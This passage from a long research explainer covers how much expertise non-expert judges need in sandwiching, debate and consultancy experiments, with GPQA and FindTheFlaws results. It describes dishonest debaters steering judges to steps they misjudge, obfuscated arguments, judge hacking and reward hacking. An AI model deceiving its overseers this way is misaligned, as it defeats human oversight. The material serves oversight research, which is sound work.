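# How much domain expertise non-expert judges need in sandwiching and debate experiments

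## What sandwiching and debate experiments ask of a non-expert judge

Scalable oversight is the part of AI safety research that deals with supervising AI systems on tasks the supervisor cannot reliably do or check alone. For example, someone who cannot program may have to accept or reject a model's code. To study how much such a person must know to judge an AI's answer, researchers give people questions they cannot answer on their own, provide help from a model or two opposing debaters, and score their verdicts against known answers. A non-expert judge in these experiments is a person who must decide which answer is right without the knowledge, text or time needed to work it out alone.

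### Sandwiching

Many of these experiments follow a design from Ajeya Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used medical advice as her first example. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had been trained on a lot of writing about symptoms and remedies, and she thought it could plausibly give a sick person better advice than strangers on Reddit or Facebook would. By default, though, it continued a prompt much as a random internet user might. A user who wanted its best advice had to get the model to produce it and then recognise it, despite having less medical knowledge than the model.

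To find out whether the user has succeeded, somebody who does know medicine has to look at the result. Cotra therefore proposed to "sandwich" the model between two groups of people, one less capable than the model at the task and one more capable, and to look for ways of helping the less capable group reproduce the judgments of the more capable one. In the version that Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, worked out, the parties have these roles:

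- The non-experts understand what the task is and try in good faith to do it well, but lack some crucial skill or knowledge. They work with the model.
- The model has most of the needed knowledge, but gives unreliable answers when somebody simply asks it.
- The experts can do the task themselves. They come in only at the end, to grade the outcome.

In a medical version of sandwiching, people without clinical training question the model and settle on advice without asking a clinician or opening a medical textbook. They might ask the same question in many ways and keep only the answers that stay the same. Doctors then grade the advice. In the discussion under her post, Cotra endorsed a commenter's demand that the experts stay out of the training process entirely. The method is practice for a time when nobody knows more than the model, so any expert help would spoil the test. Many later studies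 drop the expert group and use exam questions with an answer key, which makes scoring easy but doesn't show how well expert supervisors would have done with the same model.

Cotra left open how ignorant the non-experts should be. Her examples require very little expertise: people who cannot code supervise a coding model, people who know very little economics or physics supervise long answers in those fields, and people fluent in English or French, but not both, supervise a translator. She expected them to need a good deal of help, such as models that explain technical terms or summarise papers. The translation judge still has some relevant knowledge, however, because they are fluent in one of the languages.

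A commenter on the post doubted that this would be enough, and compared the problem to a business owner drafting a contract with a lawyer. The owner knows roughly what they want and the lawyer knows the law, but the commenter expected that an owner who also knew the law would get a much better contract. The commenter thought centuries of practice had produced no good remedy for this. On this view, a non-expert needs to know enough to ask the right questions, and honest answers can't supply that knowledge. Cotra agreed that outputs that only look good are a major problem, but thought that attempts at sandwiching could spur progress on it.

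### Debate, consultancy and open consultancy

Sandwiching specifies who takes part and who grades, but not how the judge gets help. Procedures for giving that help differ a lot in what they require of the judge.

In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two debaters defend opposing answers and a judge picks one. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, ran it like this:

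1. The organisers take a question with one right and one wrong answer and assign the answers to the two debaters at random.
2. The judge reads the question and states how probable each answer seems before hearing any argument.
3. Both debaters write an opening statement without seeing the other's.
4. The judge may ask questions or comment, and gives updated probabilities. The debaters then reply. Each speech can run to 750 characters, of which up to 250 may be verified quotations from the source text.
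5. The judge either pays a small penalty for another round or stops, and the probabilities at that point are the verdict.

The judge's score is log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the final probability the judge gives the right answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who stops immediately scores −1 at fifty-fifty, about −0.15 with 90% on the right answer, and about −3.3 with 90% on the wrong answer. Judges score best, on average, by reporting the probabilities they believe, and the 0.05 penalty gives them a reason to stop when another round would teach them little.

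In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) fixed debates at three rounds and had the judge read the finished transcript. In a variant they call interactive debate, the judge may speak after each round. In all versions of debate, the judge only has to recognise a flaw in an argument once the opposing debater has pointed it out, rather than discover it alone.

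Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy, which removes the opposing debater, as a comparison for debate. The judge still sees both answers but talks to only one adviser, the consultant, and a coin toss decides whether the consultant must defend the right answer or the wrong one. The judge asks probing questions and the consultant responds, in alternating turns, until the judge ends the exchange and chooses an answer. The consultant gets twice as much space as a debater, so a round of consultancy allows as much argument as a round of debate.

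The coin toss gives the judge even odds, as in debate, so the two procedures can be compared. It also imitates a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model by rewarding outputs that human raters approve of. If the raters cannot tell true from false, they reward whatever sounds true. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) still describes consultancy as one model arguing for an answer and responding to a weaker judge's questions.

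Real assistants, however, are not instructed to defend a wrong answer half the time. In open consultancy, the adviser argues for the answer it prefers. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, created this condition by keeping only the consultancies in which the assigned answer matched the one the model gave when asked directly. They also defined open debate, where one debater defends its preferred answer and the other opposes it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, trace the term "open consultancy" to a 2024 proposal by Roger, who also wanted to train the adviser to be convincing. Both studies omit that training, so their advisers were probably less convincing than Roger intended.

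A judge who always trusts the consultant is right 50% of the time when a coin toss decides which answer the consultant defends. Under open consultancy, where the consultant chooses the answer, that judge is right as often as the consultant would be alone. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, Gemini Pro 1.5, a Google model from 2024, chose correctly on 84% of the text-only questions that came without a source article. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) treats open consultancy as the cleaner comparison for debate, because the consultant faces no critic but also isn't handicapped by having to defend a wrong answer.

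### What a judge may lack

A judge may be unable to answer a question for different reasons. They may lack subject knowledge, such as the concepts and facts of organic chemistry or contract law. They may lack evidence, such as a document they have not seen, or they may have the document but not the time to read it. They may also lack general skills that apply to any subject, such as reading closely, following a chain of logic, or noticing that two claims cannot both be true.

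A judge has an *information gap* when they could understand a text but lack access to it or time to read it. A judge has a *knowledge gap* when they lack the concepts or training needed to understand the subject, even with the material at hand. Giving the judge all the relevant material and a free afternoon would close an information gap but leave most of a knowledge gap, since few people can learn a field in an afternoon. General skills are not part of either gap, and the judge can still use them in both cases.

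Experimenters can easily create an information gap in otherwise competent people by cutting their time or withholding facts, as a commenter on Cotra's post suggested. Michael and colleagues drew their questions from QuALITY, a reading test on long texts, and kept those that most readers got wrong with 45 seconds' access to the story but all readers got right with unlimited time. They then hid the story from the judge. Because the stories were fiction, outside knowledge didn't help, and in 91% of the debates the judge's opening probabilities were between 45% and 55%. Khan and colleagues, who used the same test, describe their non-experts as people or models that lack the information but are "otherwise as capable".

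Such a judge is a non-expert only in the limited sense of not having read the story. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how their result would carry over to larger knowledge gaps or to differences in reasoning skill. They penalized judges for extra rounds partly because an endless debate could reveal the whole story and so remove the gap. No number of 250-character quotations would close a gap in knowledge of quantum mechanics. Debaters would have to teach the subject as well as argue, and the judge would have to learn it from both of them, even though one is defending a false answer.

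The gaps can overlap. Kenton and colleagues used GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, in two forms. In one, the debaters could read an article that explains the answer and the judge could not, which added an information gap to whatever knowledge the judge already lacked. In the other, no one had an article. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), which applies the sandwiching roles to software specifications, defines its non-expert as a user with limited cognitive bandwidth *or* too little expertise in software development. Because this definition does not separate the two, an improvement for that user could come from saving attention or from making up for missing expertise.

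### How to score the help

Because the organisers know the right answers, they can compare several accuracy scores. *Unaided accuracy* is the share of questions the judge gets right before or without any help. It means little without the *chance level*, the score from blind guessing, which is 50% with two answers and 25% with four. *Model-alone accuracy* is the share the model gets right when asked directly, and a judge can match it by always deferring to the model. The *expert ceiling* is the accuracy of people who have the knowledge or text the judge lacks.

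The accuracy ceiling is rarely 100%, since some questions are arguable and some answer keys are wrong. Estimates of it differ even for the same test. Michael and colleagues estimated it at about 92.5%, based on debaters' ratings of whether the official answer was correct, while Khan and colleagues used the 89% accuracy of earlier readers who had the text in front of them as a lower bound.

These numbers combine into the share of the gap recovered:

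(assisted accuracy − unaided accuracy) / (expert ceiling − unaided accuracy)

The measure comes from work on models. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-4 on labels from a much weaker, GPT-2-level model and typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two on language tasks. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) writes the same ratio using errors instead of accuracies and notes that it usually falls between 0 and 1. With human judges, the ratio is negative whenever the help makes them less accurate overall.

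Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge answers 100 chemistry questions with two possible answers each. The judge alone gets 55 right, the model alone gets 88, and chemists get 95. After questioning the model, the judge gets 83, which recovers (83 − 55) / (95 − 55) = 28/40, or 70%, of the gap between the judge and the chemists. Copying the model's answers without reading its reasoning would have given 88 and recovered more of the gap, 33/40 or about 83%.

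A judge could end up at 83 by accepting 77 of the model's 88 right answers and catching 6 of its 12 wrong ones. Catching half of the errors takes some discernment, but the judge also rejected 11 right answers. In general, let *m* be the model-alone accuracy, *c* the share of the model's errors that the judge catches, and *r* the share of its right answers that the judge wrongly rejects. With two answers per question, the judge beats deference only if (1 − *m*)*c* > *m*·*r*. The better the model, the more discriminating the judge has to be to improve on it. If the judge catches half of the errors, it must reject fewer than about 7% of the right answers when *m* = 0.88, and fewer than about 1% when *m* = 0.98.

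A judge can also outscore the model without being able to tell good arguments from bad ones. Recchia and colleagues describe a strategy in which the judge answers the questions they know and defers to the model on the rest. Suppose the chemistry judge's 55 correct answers were 10 they knew and 45 lucky guesses on the other 90 questions. Keeping the 10 and copying the model on the 90 would give about 89 correct answers, provided the model is as accurate on those 90 as it is overall. The judge would outscore the model without evaluating any arguments, but would lose that advantage if the model also answered those 10 correctly.

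Deference is also an awkward baseline because it involves no oversight. Yet Sudhir and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* that current models are truthful enough for deference to outscore any procedure with a weak judge. They propose measuring how much more reward a model earns by arguing for the true answer than for the false one. A simpler safeguard is to report the judge's accuracy separately for questions the model gets wrong, since those are the ones that need oversight. Coin-toss consultancy produces many such cases. But as Recchia and colleagues note, it cannot show how much judges are swayed by knowing the model's real answer, and a model told to defend a falsehood may do it badly.

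Some evidence from outside this field suggests that the judge's knowledge *relative to the model's* is what matters. Recchia and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023, in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The pair usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger, but did better than either alone when the person was stronger. The average loss did not appear in the 2022–23 studies taken alone, so it may not be a general rule.

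### Two meanings of a floor

An *expertise floor* is the level of unaided expertise below which a given form of help does not make the judge reliable. The term can mean two things, and the same experiment may give different results for each.

The expertise a judge needs may mean the minimum required to benefit from help, below which the judge is equally accurate with or without it. Kenton and colleagues found something similar when they used language models as judges. Gemma 7B, the weakest of their four judges, gained nothing from reading debates, and they concluded that it was probably too weak to learn much from them.

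Or they may mean the level below which the final verdict is too unreliable to use. This floor depends on the stakes. An accuracy of 83% might be enough for sorting a reading list but would be alarming for drug doses. The hypothetical chemistry judge answered 28 more questions correctly with the model's help, so the judge is well above the first kind of floor, but the verdicts are still not reliable enough for anyone who needs 95% accuracy.

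To find either floor, researchers have to vary what the judges know while holding the questions and the help constant. A study with a single group of judges gives a result for only one level of knowledge. Researchers also can't use unaided accuracy as a measure of expertise here. A literature professor who has not seen a short story and a newcomer to chemistry with the full laboratory notes may both score 50% without help, but the professor will understand every line a debater quotes, while the newcomer may not understand the question.

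## What the theory of debate assumes the judge can do

The theory of debate implies that the judge needs enough expertise to reliably check one small step at the end of the debate. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) argued in *AI safety via debate* that, if the judge can do this, two strong debaters could bring the judge to the right answer on questions far beyond the judge's own ability. On this argument, the judge may know almost nothing about the question as a whole.

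### How a long argument narrows to one step

The argument borrows from computational complexity theory, which sorts problems by how much time or memory they take to solve. Irving and his co-authors replaced the human judge with an algorithm that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. Computer scientists consider such algorithms fast, unlike those whose running time doubles with every extra digit of input. *PSPACE* is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes questions that no known method can answer in polynomial time, such as who would win a turn-limited game of Go if both sides played perfectly.

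A fast judge *H* can answer more questions with help from debaters than it can alone. If one adviser, Alice, may supply a piece of evidence *x*, the judge can also settle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, such as whether a sudoku has a solution. This larger class is called NP. If an opponent, Bob, may then reply with *y*, Alice wins only if she has some *x* that convinces the judge whatever Bob replies, or ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) for a question *q*. Each further exchange extends this alternation of "some" and "every". When the number of exchanges may grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal debaters can get the judge to the right answer on any question in PSPACE.

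Irving and his co-authors illustrate this with an example about counting primes. There are 168 primes below 1,000, but suppose Alice claims there are 169 and the judge has no time to count.

1. Alice must say how many primes lie in each half of the range. Her two figures have to add up to 169, so at least one is wrong. She gives 95 below 500, which is true, and 74 from 500 upwards, where the true count is 73.
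2. Bob names the half that is wrong, and Alice must split that half in the same way.
3. After at most ten halvings a single number remains, say 899, which Alice has counted as prime.
4. The judge tests 899, finds that it is 29 × 31, and rules for Bob.

The judge has added a few pairs of numbers and tested one number. The same debate about primes below 2³⁰⁰ takes 300 halvings, even though that range contains more numbers than there are atoms in the observable universe. The debate follows a single path through a tree of possible arguments, but Bob could have chosen any other path. If he is good at finding errors and still can't win, that is evidence that the arguments on the other paths are sound too.

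### What remains for the judge

The judge has to check that the parts of an argument, if true, would establish its conclusion, and then check the last part. This can require little expertise. In Go, for example, a novice cannot evaluate a professional's moves but can watch two professionals play, check that they follow the rules and count the score.

The judge doesn't have to read much either. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines *Debate Query Complexity* as the smallest number of bits, or single yes-or-no items, that a judge must inspect to decide a question correctly. In a method called cross-examination, Alice writes out every step of a computation and Bob points to one that he says is wrong. If the computation has 2²⁰ steps, or about a million, the judge reads 20 bits to learn which step Bob is pointing to and 3 more to check it, which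 are Alice's result and its two inputs. For *s* steps the total is log₂(*s*) + 3. The paper proves that, for essentially everything debate can decide efficiently, it is enough for the judge to read a number of bits that grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

This saves the judge time. The proof assumes the judge is a deterministic machine that makes no mistakes, but a person who misjudged the one step Bob pointed to would get the whole question wrong.

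A judge who lacks domain knowledge may still be able to check the last step of a debate. Irving and his co-authors imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never seen. Alice says that a lemma is the first mistake, and Bob defends it. The debate narrows until Alice accepts three statements about "functors" and "adjoints" and rejects a fourth that follows from them. A judge who has never heard of a functor can still see that the fourth follows, and rules for Bob. Alice can't go back and reject one of the three, because she has already said where the first mistake is.

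The paper predicts that this example will leave readers uneasy, and asks whether people are good at checking logical statements that contain words they don't understand. It also raises the concern that a judge might follow any three consecutive statements of a long debate but lose track of the whole argument. Even a fairly capable judge can fail at plain logic. Kenton and colleagues examined 12 debates on logic problems that their strongest model judge had decided wrongly, and traced 11 of the failures to the judge's own logical errors, although the losing debater had often pointed out the flaw.

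A more serious difficulty is that much expert reasoning doesn't reduce to statements that anyone can check by their form. Irving and his co-authors note that people routinely work with complex concepts in ways they cannot formalise. A radiologist may recognise that a shadow on a scan is harmless because they have looked at thousands of scans. If the debate narrows to whether this shadow resembles harmless ones from past scans, the judge needs the same training to settle that as to answer the original question, so the narrowing hasn't helped.

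### One bad step in a thousand

Suppose debates in some field can end on any of 1,000 steps, and a judge gets 990 of them right. The judge is 99% accurate on steps drawn at random, but a dishonest debater can choose the step. In the prime-counting debate, Alice needs one extra prime and can put it anywhere. If she knows the judge believes 899 is prime, she puts it there. Bob then loses even though he plays perfectly and follows the false count down to 899.

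Bob's honest refutation thus leads the judge to a step the judge gets wrong. If Alice had placed her error at random, she would have won about once in 100 tries. Because she chooses where to put it, she wins whenever one of the ten bad steps can support her claim. A dishonest Bob can exploit the opposite mistake. If the judge wrongly believes that 907 is not prime, Bob can attack an honest Alice's count there and win.

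The damage from the ten steps depends on whether debaters can find them and how many false claims lead to them. Training on a judge's verdicts is one way for a debater to find them, although in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) an extra rebuttal partly made up for having a weaker model as the judge.

A small experiment in the 2018 paper shows errors clustering in this way. The judge was a neural network trained to recognise handwritten digits from six pixels. Two debaters saw the whole image, committed to different digits, and took turns revealing one pixel each. They could choose which pixels to show but could not lie about them. With six random pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. With debate, the honest side won on 88.9% of images, even though the liar could pick the best of nine false digits. The judge's mistakes on random pixels had been fairly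 scattered, but the lies that succeeded in debate clustered on 8 and 9, because it was easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. The debaters chose their pixels by a search with full access to the judge, which human debaters wouldn't have.

Irving and his co-authors suggest a majority vote of several judges as one remedy. Suppose that three judges each get 10 of the 1,000 steps wrong. If their errors are independent, the majority will be wrong on only about 0.3 steps on average, and most panels will get every step right. If all three misjudge the same 10 steps, the majority will get those 10 wrong too.

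Voudouris, Witte and Akata address this problem in a 2026 paper on what they call judge hacking. According to Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, the paper shows that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win, and argues that diverse juries might reduce the risk unless jurors share a bias. Voudouris and colleagues also consider it crucial to test judges on the worst claims a debater can reach. Carro and colleagues have since tried juries of people and got the best results by weighting votes by confidence, but their debaters argued assigned statements and could not search for the worst case.

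### Arguments that nobody can narrow

A judge who never errs on a single step may still reach the wrong verdict, because Bob has to find Alice's error first. The debaters in the 2018 theorem have unlimited computing power, so Bob always finds it. Real debaters don't have that power, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) credits Barnes with pointing out in 2020 how a dishonest debater could exploit this. In an *obfuscated argument*, the dishonest debater splits a false claim into many plausible parts, and neither side knows which part is false.

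Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is actually the product of two large primes. Any number that isn't prime has a prime factor no larger than its square root, so she offers two sub-claims: there is no such factor below some large number *X*, and there is none between *X* and the square root. Bob can run a fast test which shows that the number isn't prime, so he knows that one of the sub-claims is false. But he would have to factor the number to say which one, and nobody knows a practical way to do that at this size. Alice can keep splitting the sub-claim Bob challenges, and he can only guess each time. After ten splits, he has about one chance in a thousand of having chosen the false sub-claim every time. The judge then tests the last step, correctly finds nothing wrong with it, and rules for Alice.

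The judge can't simply distrust long arguments, because honest ones may look the same as dishonest ones. Either way, one debater vouches for the argument, the other insists that it contains a mistake somewhere, and every step that anyone checks turns out to be fine. In Barnes's experiments with human debaters, it seemed possible to build such an argument for every physics question studied. Part of the trouble was that an expert can be right, and justifiably confident, without having a short argument that a layperson could check line by line.

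Later protocols avoid the problem by restricting the kinds of argument that count. *Doubly-efficient debate*, from 2023, works with debaters who have limited computing power and a judge who has even less, but Li and colleagues note that it covers a narrower class of problems. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) widened the class. In its protocol, one debater breaks the claim into parts, and the other estimates how probable each part is and doesn't have to name the false one. The breakdown must be stable, meaning that small errors in the parts don't overturn the whole, and the guarantee holds only on average over many questions.

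Li and colleagues extended the guarantee to each question. In their example, Alice's claim is true if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it. If she says that 66 do and the claim is false, at least 17 of them must be bad, so Bob has about a one-in-four chance of catching her by checking one at random. If she says that only 50 do, a single bad paper could make the claim false, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. Their rules let Bob object that such an argument is too fragile, and Alice then loses. This seems a sensible rule for any subject in which people have to judge the evidence by eye.

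Li and colleagues model human judgment as an oracle that answers a debater's yes-or-no questions, and they treat every answer as correct. They say that all earlier theoretical work on debate treats human judgment as the same kind of black box, and they prove that no protocol can do substantially better than theirs without assuming more about how people judge.

The assumption matters once judges make mistakes. Suppose Alice's papers rest on other papers, which rest on others again, so Bob must pick correctly three times in a row to catch a lie. With a one-in-four chance each time, he does so in at least 1 of 64 runs, and 300 runs, far fewer than the 970,299 claims at the bottom of the tree, will expose a dishonest Alice about 99% of the time. Now suppose the judge wrongly rejects one true claim in 100, at random. If a single rejection is enough to lose, an honest Alice gets through all 300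 runs only about 5% of the time. The organisers could require several rejections, but Bob might catch a liar in only 1.6% of runs, and distinguishing that from a 1% error rate takes many more runs.

### Where this puts the floor

Irving and his co-authors concluded from their theorem that, above some threshold of judge performance, only the debaters' abilities limit what debate can do. They did not know whether people are above that threshold. One reason for doubt was *belief bias*, people's tendency to rate an argument by whether it fits their existing beliefs rather than by its logic. A judge might reject a premise that both debaters accept, and a debate that follows a single line of argument may never return to that premise. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) credits Irving and Askell (2019) with the related idea that debate usefully amplifies a judge's abilities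 only above a minimum level of capability.

That level depends on how people reason, so finding it takes experiments on people. The 2018 paper called for debates in which experts have more time than the judge, more information, or expertise that the judge lacks. As a shortcut while models were still weaker than people at most tasks, it also proposed giving the debaters a source that the judge can't see, which replaces "thinks better" with "knows more". Many later studies did this and so tested only an information gap. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, the future gap between judges and AI systems will probably involve much more than information.

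Anyone who wants to rely on debate in practice will need the missing measurements. In 2025 Buhl and colleagues sketched a safety case based on debate. A safety case is a structured argument that an AI system is safe enough to use. According to *Can we trust the judge*, their proposal would train one debater against a fixed opponent to uncover flaws that a human judge might miss. This could produce better objections, but a judge would still have to recognise that they are good.

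If the debaters are good enough to narrow every dispute, the result in effect depends on how accurately the judge decides the steps where debates end, rather than the original question. The hypothetical chemistry judge who gets 55% of questions right alone would start to benefit from debate once they judged more than 55% of those steps correctly, and would need to reach 95% to match the chemists. If a dishonest debater steers the debate, the result depends on the judge's accuracy on the steps that debater can steer it to, which may be far below the judge's average.

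The same judge could therefore meet the theory's minimum requirement in one dispute about organic chemistry and fall short of it in another. They may get nearly every final step right when it involves only arithmetic or plain logic, but still be guessing when they have to decide whether a proposed mechanism is plausible. We can't work out from complexity theory how often disputes in chemistry, medicine or law end in each kind of step.

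## How non-experts do alone on expert-level questions

Without knowing how accurate the judges are on their own, we can't tell how much the help added or whether the judges were non-experts. Some may have studied the subject, or the questions may be easier than the organisers thought. In either case, a good result is weak evidence of how well people who know less would do.

People without a model can still search the web or read a textbook chapter. If only the assisted group may do that, its advantage could come from those sources rather than the model. A fair baseline gives unaided judges the same time and sources as everyone else. The *Confirmation bias* study has such a group, with web search only. The best-known baseline for expert-level science comes from GPQA, the question set that Kenton and colleagues used.

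### How GPQA measured non-experts

Rein, Hou and colleagues published GPQA, short for "Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A", in November 2023. Its questions cover biology, physics and chemistry and have four options each. The team wanted questions that clever people from other fields could not answer even by searching the web, and produced each one in stages:

1. An expert, who has a PhD in the field or is working towards one, writes a question and explains the answer.
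2. A second expert in the same field tries to answer it and comments, and the writer may revise it once.
3. A third expert answers the resulting version.
4. Three non-experts try it.

The non-experts who answered GPQA's questions were highly skilled. *GPQA is not a reasoning benchmark* (From the New World) describes them as PhD candidates in other domains, so a physicist might face a question on organic chemistry. They could use the web freely, were offered large bonuses, and spent over 35 minutes on each question on average. They got 34% right, against 25% for guessing.

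Experts answered 65% of the questions correctly. In about a quarter of the cases where they disagreed with the question's writer, they later described a mistake of their own. Counting those cases as agreement raises the figure to 74%, which is roughly the share of questions with an answer specialists can agree on. Some of the remaining questions are probably ambiguous or wrong.

Guessing accounts for much of the non-experts' 34% score, so the gap in knowledge between them and the experts is wider than the gap in scores. If each person either knew the answer or guessed among all four options, capable non-experts knew about 12% of the answers after half an hour of searching (0.12 + 0.88 × 0.25 = 0.34), and experts knew about 53%. These estimates are only rough, because people can often rule out an option or two.

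### Why searching helped so little

An example question in Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, part of the documentation for a collection of AI tests, gives the lifetimes of two quantum states and asks which of four energy differences would be large enough to tell their energies apart. A short-lived state has a slightly uncertain energy, and the uncertainty is roughly a physical constant, ħ, divided by the lifetime. For the shorter-lived state, which lasts a billionth of a second, the uncertainty is a little under a millionth of an electronvolt. The correct answer is the only option larger than that.

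Anyone who knows the rule can answer in a minute. The rule is easy to find online, but the question doesn't mention it. A non-expert has to suspect that lifetime and energy are connected before they know what to search for, and then has to recognise the right formula among several similar ones. Web access supplies much of the missing information, so a score this close to chance suggests that these people mostly lacked knowledge of the subject.

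*GPQA is not a reasoning benchmark* instead treats the questions as tests of retrieving information that search engines don't bring up. If that is right, some non-experts may have failed only because they never found the right page. The scores can't show whether this happened, but an experiment could test it by giving non-experts the relevant textbook pages and measuring how many more questions they get right. The example above suggests that the pages would help some people a lot and leave others still unable to answer, but without the experiment this is little more than a guess.

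The 34% that non-experts scored on GPQA is also specific to questions that experts wrote to be hard to answer by searching. An outsider with a browser would do better on much of what a chemist is asked in a working week, because it can be looked up. The score therefore doesn't measure how well non-experts do on expert work in general.

A second kind of selection affects *Diamond*, the 198-question subset of GPQA that most people now use. Most non-experts got each of these questions wrong, while either both checking experts got it right or one did and the other made a clear mistake. This filter lowers the recorded non-expert score even if it has no effect on difficulty. Suppose three people guess on every question, and the organisers keep only questions that at most one of them got right. The kept questions will split evenly between those that nobody got right and those that one person did,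 so the three guessers will score about 17% on them. Three new guessers would score 25% on the same questions. A study that gave the new group a useless assistant and compared their score with the original one would report a gain of eight points.

Sources often attribute published GPQA accuracy figures to the wrong question set. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a page of independent test results, gives 65% for experts and 34% for non-experts on Diamond, but the 65% comes from the complete, unfiltered set. Inside Job's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), a less authoritative leaderboard, gives 69.7% for PhD-level experts on Diamond. Anyone who uses non-experts on Diamond needs to measure their unaided accuracy anew.

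### Models above the experts

GPQA suited sandwiching well when it appeared because the best GPT-4 baseline scored 39%, according to Steel.dev, slightly above the non-experts and far below the experts.

That order didn't last. OpenAI reported 87.7% on Diamond for its o3 model in December 2024. It released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and Vellum, a software company, reports that OpenAI's announcement gave a Diamond score of 96.0%. In its own tests, Artificial Analysis measured 96.3% and 96.1% for Astra in two settings, and 95.3% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) no longer adds new models because scores have saturated.

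Experts therefore can't serve as the upper layer of the sandwich here. If we take accuracy to be 69.7% for experts and 25% for a guessing non-expert, a judge who copies Astra would recover about 160% of the gap between them. A typical expert also couldn't reliably grade the model's answers, because on most of the questions where the two disagree, the official answer matches the model's.

The official answers can still be used for grading, but only while they are more reliable than the model. Astra's score means it differs from the answer key on seven or eight of the 198 questions. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had specialists recheck Diamond for *FindTheFlaws* and set aside seven questions because the specialists disagreed with the question writers. These may not be the same questions, but a judge who accepts an Astra answer that the key marks wrong may be right.

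A high score doesn't prove that the answer key is correct. One quantum physics question contains a wrong formula, but a specialist could still find the official answer by eliminating the other options. A model can do the same, or learn what kinds of mistakes question writers make. Recchia and colleagues cite an estimate that 74% to 100% of GPQA Diamond's answers are correct, and they think the lower end is too pessimistic given o3's score.

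Researchers can again test a model that falls between non-experts and experts by using an older one, such as the 2023 version of GPT-4. This would show whether non-experts can supervise a model that is often wrong about graduate science. But they will need to supervise models that are rarely wrong, whose few errors are harder to find and verify.

### FindTheFlaws

An answer key shows which answer is right, but it can't show whether a judge understood why. A judge may reject a bad argument because its tone seemed off, and score the same as one who found the mistake. FindTheFlaws, by a team that includes the lead authors of *Confirmation bias*, supplies long solutions in which experts have marked the errors. It has five datasets:

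- *Modified TheoremQA* has 95 questions, mostly from mathematics, science and engineering. GPT-4 inserted an error into a correct solution to each, and the team checked and revised the results.
- *Adversarial MedQA* has 319 medical exam questions, chosen so that GPT-4 got 80% wrong. Practising clinicians criticised the model's answers.
- *GPQA Diamond Plus* has 191 Diamond questions, each with a correct solution and a deceptive one. The team asked its experts, most of them with PhDs, for errors subtle enough to fool a non-expert who had time to search the web and a calculator.
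- *Python650* has about 650 programming problems. Half come with working code and half with code that contains a subtle bug, and programmers assessed arguments for and against each.
- *CELS* covers contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. At least two specialists reviewed every sentence of 452 arguments written by models.

The models had to decide whether a solution or sentence was correct and, if it wasn't, identify the error. The second task is much harder to pass by luck. Guessing gives an even chance of correctly accepting or rejecting a solution, but only a one in ten chance of naming the first wrong step out of ten.

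On GPQA Diamond Plus, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude 3.7 Sonnet at telling correct solutions from flawed ones, but it located the first error in 41% of the flawed solutions, compared with 65% for Claude.

In the March 2025 version, Lojban was the only subject in which experts clearly outperformed every model tested. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) then updated *FindTheFlaws* with newer models, including o3. The percentages below are the shares of errors that experts and each version's best model described the same way as the reference experts.

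| Material | Experts | Best model, 2025 version | Best model, 2026 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lojban | 86.7% | 71.5% | 86.6% |
| Surgery | 84.6% | 81.9% | 81.9% |
| Law | 58.7% | 81.9% | 81.9% |
| Arguments about code | 59.6% | 60.6% | 76.8% |
| Adversarial MedQA | 34.4% | 66.2% | 80.4% |

OpenAI's o3 came out less than three weeks after the first version and matched the Lojban expert, although every other model in the update still scored well below the expert. The experts' small lead in surgery is within the margin of error because it is based on only 39 flawed sentences. GPQA Diamond Plus isn't in the table because it has no human baseline. Its comparison figure comes from a model that was given both solutions, labelled as correct and flawed.

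The expert scores in medicine measure how far one clinician agreed with others, and the clinicians often disagreed, so I would not read the low scores as incompetence. Many had trained in Britain, while the exam reflects American practice. Each clinician matched the official answer on between 51% and 59% of the five-option questions, with web access and a median of 29 minutes per question. A Claude model also judged whether two descriptions named the same error, which may have favoured some styles of answer.

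The clinicians could read GPT-4's answer while forming their own, so their scores weren't unaided. One of them agreed with the model on 69% of the first 149 questions and with the official answer on 46%. The team then told the clinicians that the model did badly on this set, and on the remaining questions both of that clinician's figures were 58%. The other clinicians' answers hardly changed. The two batches contained different questions, so the comparison isn't clean, but it suggests that one trained doctor had been relying on a model that was usually wrong. If experts see the model's answer before giving their own, the measured expert ceiling can be too low.

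### Human judges on GPQA questions

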